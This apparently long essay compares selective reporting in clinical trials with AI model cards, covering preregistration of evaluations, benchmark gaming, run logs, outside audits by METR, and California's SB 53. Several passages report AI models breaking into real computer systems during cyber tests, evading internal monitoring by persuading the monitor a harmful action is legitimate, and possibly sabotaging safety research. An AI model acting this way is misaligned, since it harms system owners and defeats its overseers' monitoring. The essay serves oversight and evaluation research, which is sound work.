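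A fairer criticism is that counting discrepancies doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. The team deliberately made no judgement about that, and many of the missing secondary outcomes may not have mattered much. But its coding seems to have been reliable. Trial authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes, and they found two among 756 discrepancies. The team also followed its own rule by disclosing in the paper that it had added two measures after finishing data collection. It had hoped to keep checking new trials, but stopped because of the workload and because journals rejected most of its letters.

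Developers could easily repeat the journals' mistake with model cards, because endorsing a reporting standard takes little effort if nobody checks the card against it before publication. Complaints made later come when most readers have finished with the card.

### Who posts their results

A legal requirement to post results can increase reporting. Zou and colleagues examined 142 trials behind the FDA's approval of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Companies registered 64% of the 101 trials from before the 2007 law applied and posted results for 10%. They registered and posted results for all 41 trials from after it applied.

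Universities that the law doesn't reach have a much worse record. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about nine in ten of the universities' overdue or completed trials on that registry had no posted results, 1,468 trials in all. The World Health Organization recommends posting within a year, but the US law, as the tracking tool then applied it, covered only four of the trials. (The researchers counted results on ClinicalTrials.gov alone, so some of the trials will have appeared in journals.)

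The contrast exaggerates the effect of the law. A company seeking approval for a drug must show its trials to the FDA anyway and has staff for the paperwork, while a professor with a small grant may have neither the obligation nor the staff. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* also points out that most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law, for instance because they only observe patients or test behavioural treatments.

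Researchers who post results have at least become faster at it. The median delay fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*. The 2020 figure is probably too low, because slower researchers had not yet had time to post results from that year's trials. Other scientists urgently needed data from the COVID-19 trials, but by October 2021, at least four months after each trial's report had come out, researchers had posted results for only 17% of the trials whose registry allowed it.

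### Whether registration changed the findings

If registration stopped researchers from picking favourable outcomes, fewer trials should now report success. The best-known evidence for this is Kaplan and Irvin's (2015) *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

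Another of their findings suggests how registration could have caused this. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. Researchers free to choose their primary outcome at the end could have claimed success in nearly half the trials, which is not far from the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the comparisons had not become tougher. Companies' involvement should have produced more positive results, not fewer. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show that registration caused the decline.

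The trials' primary outcomes also changed. Going by the list in the paper, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can usually change such measures more easily than it can prevent deaths. But this doesn't explain much of the decline in the share of trials finding a benefit, because the share also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from about 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

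A bigger difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers must have registered them partway through, or even near the end. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, as did one of the seven that began in 2000 or later. The decline had therefore already reached trials designed in the 1990s. Late registration can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes if they register before seeing the results, but the dates suggest that other changes in that decade contributed to the decline. A more direct test would be to check whether the 17 successful early trials changed any outcomes from their original protocols.

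The evidence on publication is a little more direct. In the sample collected by Zou and colleagues, companies published all of their positive trials before the 2007 law, but only about 66% of the others. After the law, they published every trial and were less likely to present a disappointing one as a success. But only six of the later trials had disappointing results, and even at the old rate of 66%, there would be about an 8% chance that all six would be published. Public anger and lawsuits over drugs such as paroxetine may have made companies more careful even without the law.

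Comparing trials from the same year avoids some of these problems. In the cancer trials published in 2015, researchers switched outcomes in 14% of the trials they had registered before recruiting patients and 24% of those they registered late. A gap that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time, and researchers who register early may be more careful in other ways. About half of the switches were minor, such as a reworded outcome. These results are consistent with a real but moderate benefit from registering on time.

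### What a registry lets outsiders see

The remedies achieved little as advice alone. Registration spread once editors could reject papers on unregistered trials and the law required registration, and companies posted results when a regulator was reviewing the same trials. Accurate reporting of outcomes seems to have changed the least, because it depended on editors checking each paper against the trial's plan, and they often didn't.

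Even without enforcement, registries gave outsiders a way to detect outcome switching. The *COMPare* team could check a trial in a few hours without anyone's permission, whereas critics of Study 329 needed a lawsuit and about 10,000 pages of company documents to show what had happened. A registry that keeps old versions of each entry also shows when researchers changed a planned outcome, which helps readers distinguish a sensible early amendment from a late change made to rescue a disappointing result.

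Readers can also check a paper against the results posted in the trial registry. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the registry with papers on large, late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. A discrepancy may be trivial and doesn't show which version is right, but it gives readers a specific question to ask.

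Outsiders still have to check published trial results against regulatory records. *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (Kennedy, 2026) argues that a trial of a recent antidepressant appeared in a leading psychiatry journal as a clear success after the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy, a psychiatrist, says he spent more than 200 hours on regulatory papers, trial documents and legal filings to make the case. Few doctors would do that before writing a prescription, or customers before choosing an AI model.

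A public protocol can make it much quicker to check whether a paper reports the outcomes its trial planned to measure. If SmithKline Beecham had put its protocol for Study 329 in a public registry, any reader of the 2001 paper could have found out in an afternoon that the protocol did not include four of the eight outcomes in the paper's table.

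## Whether a registered plan can bind when tests can be rerun at will

Researchers who register a clinical trial on time can't have seen its results, because no patient in the trial has taken the drug yet. An AI developer, however, can run its safety tests before registering a plan. Over a weekend, it could test twenty versions of a model, find the test and settings that give the best score, and then register that combination as its plan. The plan would still be dated before the official run, and the model card would match it.

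Researchers register clinical trials late too, but hospitals, ethics committees and patients know when a trial began. Only the developer knows when it first ran a test on its own computers, so a dated plan is much weaker evidence for a model card than for a trial.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran economics experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 in place of people, for about $50 in total. He doubted that preregistration would stop researchers from searching such experiments for a striking result. He thought a registry works for ordinary experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost, but when a run costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". He preferred that researchers publish experiments anyone can rerun at the push of a button, so that others can check whether slightly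 different wording changes the result.

That is a good remedy for an academic experiment with public materials. It's less useful for a model card, because developers have good reasons to keep their test prompts secret, and outsiders often can't get the model without its safeguards.

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from how easy it is to rerun tests. She argues that this ease will tempt researchers to keep trying until something works, and that registration restores some of the restraint that existed when experiments were harder to run. She notes that researchers can redo a review that pools published studies as often as they like, yet registering these reviews in advance now has wide support. She also points out that rerunning a published experiment doesn't reveal the versions its authors tried and dropped.

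Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen beforehand influence an estimate, to show how much room there is for searching. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of the experiment. She scored each on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and truthfully report that all three showed human-like anchoring, and readers would probably take the use of three models for a check on the result's robustness.

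Vaccaro offers the range only as an illustration, and it exaggerates what a careful researcher could get away with. Each version uses one model and one question, and some of the variation may reflect real differences between models. But safety tests have a similar weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered study of how the software built around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The paper describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

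Vaccaro accepts that researchers could search first and register afterwards, so her template includes questions about earlier prompts and models and about whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Researchers must also confirm that they haven't begun collecting the data. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one may not be wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. Like CONSORT's guidance on adaptive trials, the template allows changes partway through if the plan describes them in advance.

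All this depends on the researchers' word. Vaccaro answers that a false statement on record is riskier than silence, which may be especially true for a company that regulators or customers could sue. However, a large developer might unknowingly give a wrong number. If dozens of staff test hundreds of versions of a model, perhaps nobody knows how often the company has run a particular test.

### Registering before the model exists

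Thomas and colleagues suggest registering a plan for a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can look at the results early. They want to prevent p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until a result counts as statistically significant. Researchers who use a language model to label data can do this by rewording the prompt or changing the settings until the labels support the conclusion they want.

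Under the proposed protocol, researchers experiment freely on current models and settle on a procedure. They then register the exact prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule must be clear enough for a stranger to apply to a new release, so it might name certain model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researchers run the registered procedure on it and report the result. If the model gives too many unusable answers, they move on to the next qualifying model.

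To test the protocol, the team used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, randomness and whether the model judged items singly or in batches of ten. Both tasks had known answers, so any striking finding had to be false. The team then checked how often a configuration that misled one model also misled the next. If *H*(*m*, *c*) is 1 when configuration *c* produces a false finding on model *m*, and 0 when it doesn't, then

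mitigation rate = (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 and *H*(next model, *c*) = 0) / (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 and a next model to test)

The "next model" is the next one released that gives valid answers under the same configuration.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 reviews of scientific papers from 2020 | 100 pairs of diary entries from consecutive days |
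| Question for the model | Did a person or an AI write this? | On which day did this person eat fewer calories? |
| True answer | AI wrote none of them | The second day, about half the time |
| What counts as a false finding | "AI" for at least 3% | "Second day" for at least 53% |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, absent in the next model | 17 | 32 |
| Mitigation rate (95% margin) | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |
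| False findings as a share of all valid runs | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's full results, helps to interpret the mitigation rates. In the food diary task, 24% of all runs produced a false finding, and a configuration that had misled one model misled the next 27% of the time. Choosing a configuration because it had worked before therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage. In the peer review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so choosing this way still helped somewhat. Many of the remaining false findings in the diary task probably come from the low threshold, which is only 3 percentage points above the true value, while the standard error with 100 pairs is about 5 points.

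Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had misled the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

The protocol still worked fairly well when researchers tried to beat it. When they registered whichever configuration had the strongest effect on the latest model, or had worked most often in the past, the mitigation rate was still at least 60%. It was at least 50% when they used models from only one company, though some of those samples were very small. Real effects replicated about as well on the next model as in a repeat test of the same one. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about ten days for a new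 model.

Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false finding under at least one configuration. A researcher who waited for a new model but did not register a plan could therefore still have found one by trying different configurations.

The evidence covers two simple tasks, each with two possible answers and 100 items, so it's unclear how well the protocol would work for long conversations or graded answers. Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. Registries offer some protection against this, since AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework requires private plans to become public after a set period.

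### Planning the next model's tests in the current card

A developer could adapt this idea by publishing the test plan for its next model in the card for the current one. The card for Model B would list the tests for Model C, with their metrics, settings and thresholds for concern. Anyone could later compare the two cards. If Model C did not exist when the plan was published, the developer could not have chosen the tests by looking at its scores.

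The next model may well exist in some form when a developer publishes the current card. Anthropic released Fable models in June, September and November 2026, and a company working at that pace could already be testing early versions of the next one. The developer would have to disclose which versions it had already tested, and on which tests. It could also plan two models ahead, but then more of the tests would be out of date by the time it used them.

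A bigger difference is that the researchers in the protocol don't control the next model, so they can't adjust Grok 4.20 to suit their prompts. A developer that knows the tests for its own Model C can train the model on similar prompts, check the score and retrain it.

Singh and colleagues measured how much such training can help. They trained several copies of a model with the same training budget but different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, the site that ranks models by users' votes. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. When Arena data made up 70% of the training data, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks.

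LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen in the live ranking. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it makes the result more relevant to model cards, because many safety tests are also fixed sets of prompts with an AI judge.

Developers should train models to handle harmful requests better, and a published plan may encourage this. But a model can improve more on the test than in real use. If Model C has learned to refuse the 4,000 prompts in the plan but still answers the same requests when they are reworded, its score will be accurate for those prompts but will overstate how well it handles harmful requests in real use.

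### Prompts that outsiders keep

The obvious remedy is to publish the plan but have an outside body write the prompts and keep them private. The developer would know, for example, that the test covers self-harm in four languages, how the grader works and what counts as a bad result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, shows that an outside body can supply every part of a test. The consortium provides the prompts, the standard for judging answers and the grades. A group of language models judges the answers, and people rate a small share of them as a check.

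Prompts are difficult to keep secret once testing starts, because the developer can record any that the tester sends to a model on the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every question that users send to those models. The outside body would therefore need its own copy of the model, new prompts for each release, or a promise that the developer won't keep the prompts. It could reuse some old prompts to compare models, but should report those scores separately.

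### Private tries on a public ranking

Hiding test prompts alone doesn't prevent selective reporting. Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day, so developers can't know them all beforehand, but a developer can still enter many private versions of a model and release the best.

Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified which companies' models were behind the anonymous names. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, they found 10 from Google and another 16 from Meta on the site's separate image ranking. In a second experiment, they entered two different candidates for the same release that had both done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, unlike the gap between the two identical copies.

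The operators replied that the advantage is small. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of direct comparisons. They also say that Singh and colleagues got a much larger figure from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Their paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators' estimate seems more accurate for variants that hardly differ, but even 11 points could separate two models by a few places, as the gap between the identical copies did.

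LMArena also says that any developer may test private variants, and that choosing a better model this way is good. Its best argument is that if a variant wins because its first voters happened to like it, new voters will correct the score after release. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

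Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules, which go further in some ways. Every model that has been through anonymous testing now gets a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tried. Once the site starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the site will publish the score. A developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. But developers can still test several private variants, withdraw them and receive the results in confidence. Singh and colleagues had urged the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, perhaps three.

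The written confirmation addresses the separate problem that the tested model may not be the one people use. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, says of Llama 4 that "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. A registered plan guards against this if it names the exact release version, as Model B's does.

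A model card score isn't updated by new votes after release, so any luck in it is permanent. Developers can correct for luck by choosing the version they will release, testing it once on prompts they have never used, and publishing that score as the headline figure. If an outside body runs the test but lets them submit ten versions and see each score, they can still pick the luckiest, even if they never see a prompt. The outside body should allow only one official attempt or publish every attempt.

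### Sealed plans

Some developers may not want to publish their plans months ahead, because rivals could learn what the next model can do or attackers could learn what the tests leave out. They could instead deposit a sealed plan that becomes public on the day of release. They could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Once the plan is public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the file.

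Sealing a plan doesn't stop the developer from training for the tests, since the developer wrote it. A separate testing team might help by writing the plan and keeping it from the people who train the model, but outsiders would have to trust that it stayed secret. A developer could also seal five different plans and open only the one with the most flattering results. To prevent this, every sealed plan would have to become public on a fixed date, including plans for models that the developer never released.

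### Logs of every run

With a log of every run, researchers would not have to rely on memory and honesty to answer the question in Vaccaro's template. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, used a small version of this approach. The researchers fixed the test data, scoring rules and stopping point before the formal test, limited the number of modifications to the system, and recorded every failed attempt. After seeing the formal test data, they could not use it both to improve the system and to confirm that the improvement had worked.

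For each run, a developer's log could record the date, exact model version, prompts, settings and score. The invented log below covers tests of Model C on harmful requests. The tests use two sets of 4,000 prompts, both written after Model B was finished. The developer used the first set during training, and an outside body kept the second.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Unsafe answers | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
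| 3 June | C, version 1 | Development set | 7.2% | More training followed |
| 17 June | C, version 2 | Development set | 5.6% | More training followed |
| 1 July | C, version 3 | Development set | 3.4% | Chosen for release |
| 1 July | B | Development set | 5.4% | Comparison |
| 8 July | C, version 3 | Held-back set | 2.9% | Discarded: system prompt left on by mistake |
| 9 July | C, version 3 | Held-back set | 5.1% | Official result |
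| 9 July | B | Held-back set | 5.3% | Comparison |

Without the second set, the developer could report that unsafe answers had fallen from 5.4% to 3.4%, a cut of more than a third. Model C is barely better than Model B on the prompts the developer had never used, and the difference could easily be chance. Model B scores about the same on both sets, so the held-back prompts are probably not much harder. Most of Model C's apparent improvement therefore seems to come from training for the development prompts. Readers can also use the log to judge whether the developer had a good reason to discard the run of 8 July, which gave a much better score.

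Leading developers test their models constantly, so a full list of runs could have thousands of rows, which few readers would want. The model card could list individual runs only for its headline tests and give totals for the rest, such as "312 runs of the development set on 41 versions".

If staff fill in the log by hand, they can forget a run or leave out an embarrassing one. Test software that records each run automatically would prevent accidental omissions, although a developer could still run a copy of the test elsewhere. The developer couldn't run the test with the held-back prompts without the outside body, so that body would have its own record of every attempt.

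## Who should check the figures and what can compel disclosure

A developer's log of every test run is convincing only if someone outside the company can check that it is complete. To find out what was left out, that person needs access to the company's test records and the chance to question the staff who ran the tests.

The best argument for outside checking is that it can uncover what a developer has missed, even an honest one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to reveal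 it, without METR having to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Outsiders also catch small mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one. An error like that is hard to notice without seeing the individual answers. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

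### Audits and their levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Its model is the financial audit, in which an accountant sees a company's private records and publishes a conclusion that investors can use. The paper argues that publishing more information can't solve the problem alone, because some details are rightly confidential and others need an expert to interpret them. It adds that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

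An AI auditor would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Auditors could set their own metrics instead of only confirming the figures the developer had picked. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as AI's role in self-harm. Auditors could therefore examine conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic's safety framework leaves out.

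Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for leading models |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
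| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the lowest level could confirm every figure on a developer's list of tests and still not know that the list was incomplete. An auditor at the second level would be more likely to find a forgotten or neglected result, but might still miss one that the company had hidden. Audits in the next few years are likely to be better at catching carelessness than fraud. Carelessness may well be the more common problem, judging by the evidence on clinical trials.

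Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a new system prompt or an updated model can make a conclusion misleading within days. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several contributors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

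### Audit Cards

Evaluators can also report selectively. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard description of each evaluation, which a developer could include in its model card. The description covers six subjects and explains the evaluators' choices, assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each subject 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account.

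| Subject | What the report should say | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the findings go out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the tests and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access | Which version and safeguards they tested, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
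| Integrity | Who chose them and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to report an error | 1.10 |

Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute scored zero on this. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low one doesn't mean that the evaluation was biased. But the reports covered access and payment worst, and a reader deciding how far to trust an outside evaluator would want to know about those two subjects more than almost anything else.

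### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

METR's more recent reviews do state their terms, and they show how much difference private evidence can make. In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers severe risks across its models and, like a model card, contains evidence that Anthropic selected. Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. METR could read the internal version, which included material that Anthropic had removed from the public one.

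Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on that internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they did not trust the report's methods to detect a high risk if there had been one. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on the conclusion for long, because models' capabilities are growing quickly.

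The withheld material included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that the public report understated the risk from two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research and overstated the strength of the monitoring. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

METR also found fault with a benchmark of covert abilities that Anthropic had used to estimate whether a model could evade monitoring inside the company. According to METR, the benchmark left out some important methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models had since used such methods in real incidents. A reader of the public report would have reached the right overall conclusion but had too much confidence in the safeguards behind it.

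### A factor of two

In November, METR published the results of a longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The two projects had different terms.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Faster AI research |
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The internal report, company data and about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or remove anything | To remove non-public information |
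| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The last entry comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the assessment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so it mattered to readers whether the figure was above or below two.

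*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

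Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below the threshold of two. But readers could easily have taken the wording to mean that the company was well below the threshold, when its staff thought it might already have passed it. Publishing a central estimate and a range would have prevented the misunderstanding without revealing trade secrets.

METR gave a range for its main estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the rate at about twice the earlier one, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. On one benchmark index the figure was 1.9, and METR's other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. This spread shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, as the eight definitions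 of bleeding did in the TRIGGER trial.

But they can't check the rest of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than removing evidence without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's account of what was removed instead of Anthropic's.

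### Evaluators who depend on the developer

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would rather show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

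METR can now publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can then say publicly what level of access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and fewer publication rights, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its approval to publish.

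Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the work.

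METR's record offers some evidence both for and against its independence. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and its reviews contain criticism that a company would not have chosen to print. But in its May, October and November reviews, it found fault with Anthropic's evidence or methods and still agreed that the risk was low. The risk may have been low each time. A stronger test of METR's independence will come when it thinks Anthropic's conclusion is wrong.

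Evaluators elsewhere often have far less access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. Several may have to share one connection with a usage limit, which rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that reveals an omitted result may worry about being left out of the next round. Voluntary access is therefore a weak protection against selective reporting, although Chan's remark doesn't show that any evaluator has kept quiet for this reason.

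Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work and says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. These rules would help, but someone would have to enforce them.

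### Promises to publish

Developers have also promised to publish safety results, with mixed success. In July 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on major new models. The reports were to include "the safety evaluations conducted", significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar commitments in October 2023, under a G7 code, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul.

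Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that there was still no card on 9 April, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, so the company apparently had results that customers couldn't see. Google would not say whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. Earlier that year, OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research system weeks late.

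Google published a card that spring, but its reporting of biological and chemical tests fell well short of the STREAM standard. The promises had no firm deadline, required format or penalty, though they gave journalists something definite to hold the company to. Timing seems better for at least some of the 2026 cards, including GPT-6 Astra's. Companies have since promised, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

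Customers don't seem to be pressing developers to disclose more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. Almost all had a model card, but only 75% had fields specifically about safety. The safety text was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of the tests or failures behind it. The number of safety and governance terms in a card had almost no relationship with the model's download count. Counting terms is a crude measure, but if customers rewarded thorough documentation, there would probably be at least a weak correlation.

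### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made part of the voluntary promise mandatory from January 2026. As Chae and colleagues note, it applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while the threshold for the corresponding duties in the European Union's AI Act is 10<sup>25</sup>. Most models on Hugging Face fall far below both thresholds.

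SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new model, and the report can be part of a model card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The late Gemini card would now be a legal problem if the model was above the law's threshold for models.

But the law lets developers write the safety framework that determines which assessments they carry out. It also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A developer could comply with these provisions while publishing only its favourable results on self-harm, child safety or political bias, or no results at all. Consumer protection law might still apply to a misleading claim, but it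 doesn't require a complete list of tests.

Omitting a bad result is legally riskier when the result concerns catastrophic risk, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer ran two tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and summarised only the reassuring one, the state could argue that the summary was misleading. The developer could reply that it had good reason to think the other test was faulty, which would be hard to disprove without a test plan registered in advance.

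An employee would be the most likely person to notice selective reporting, and the law protects certain staff who report serious dangers. It also requires developers that remove sensitive material from their published documents to keep the full version for five years, so investigators could compare the two. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the fullest duties.

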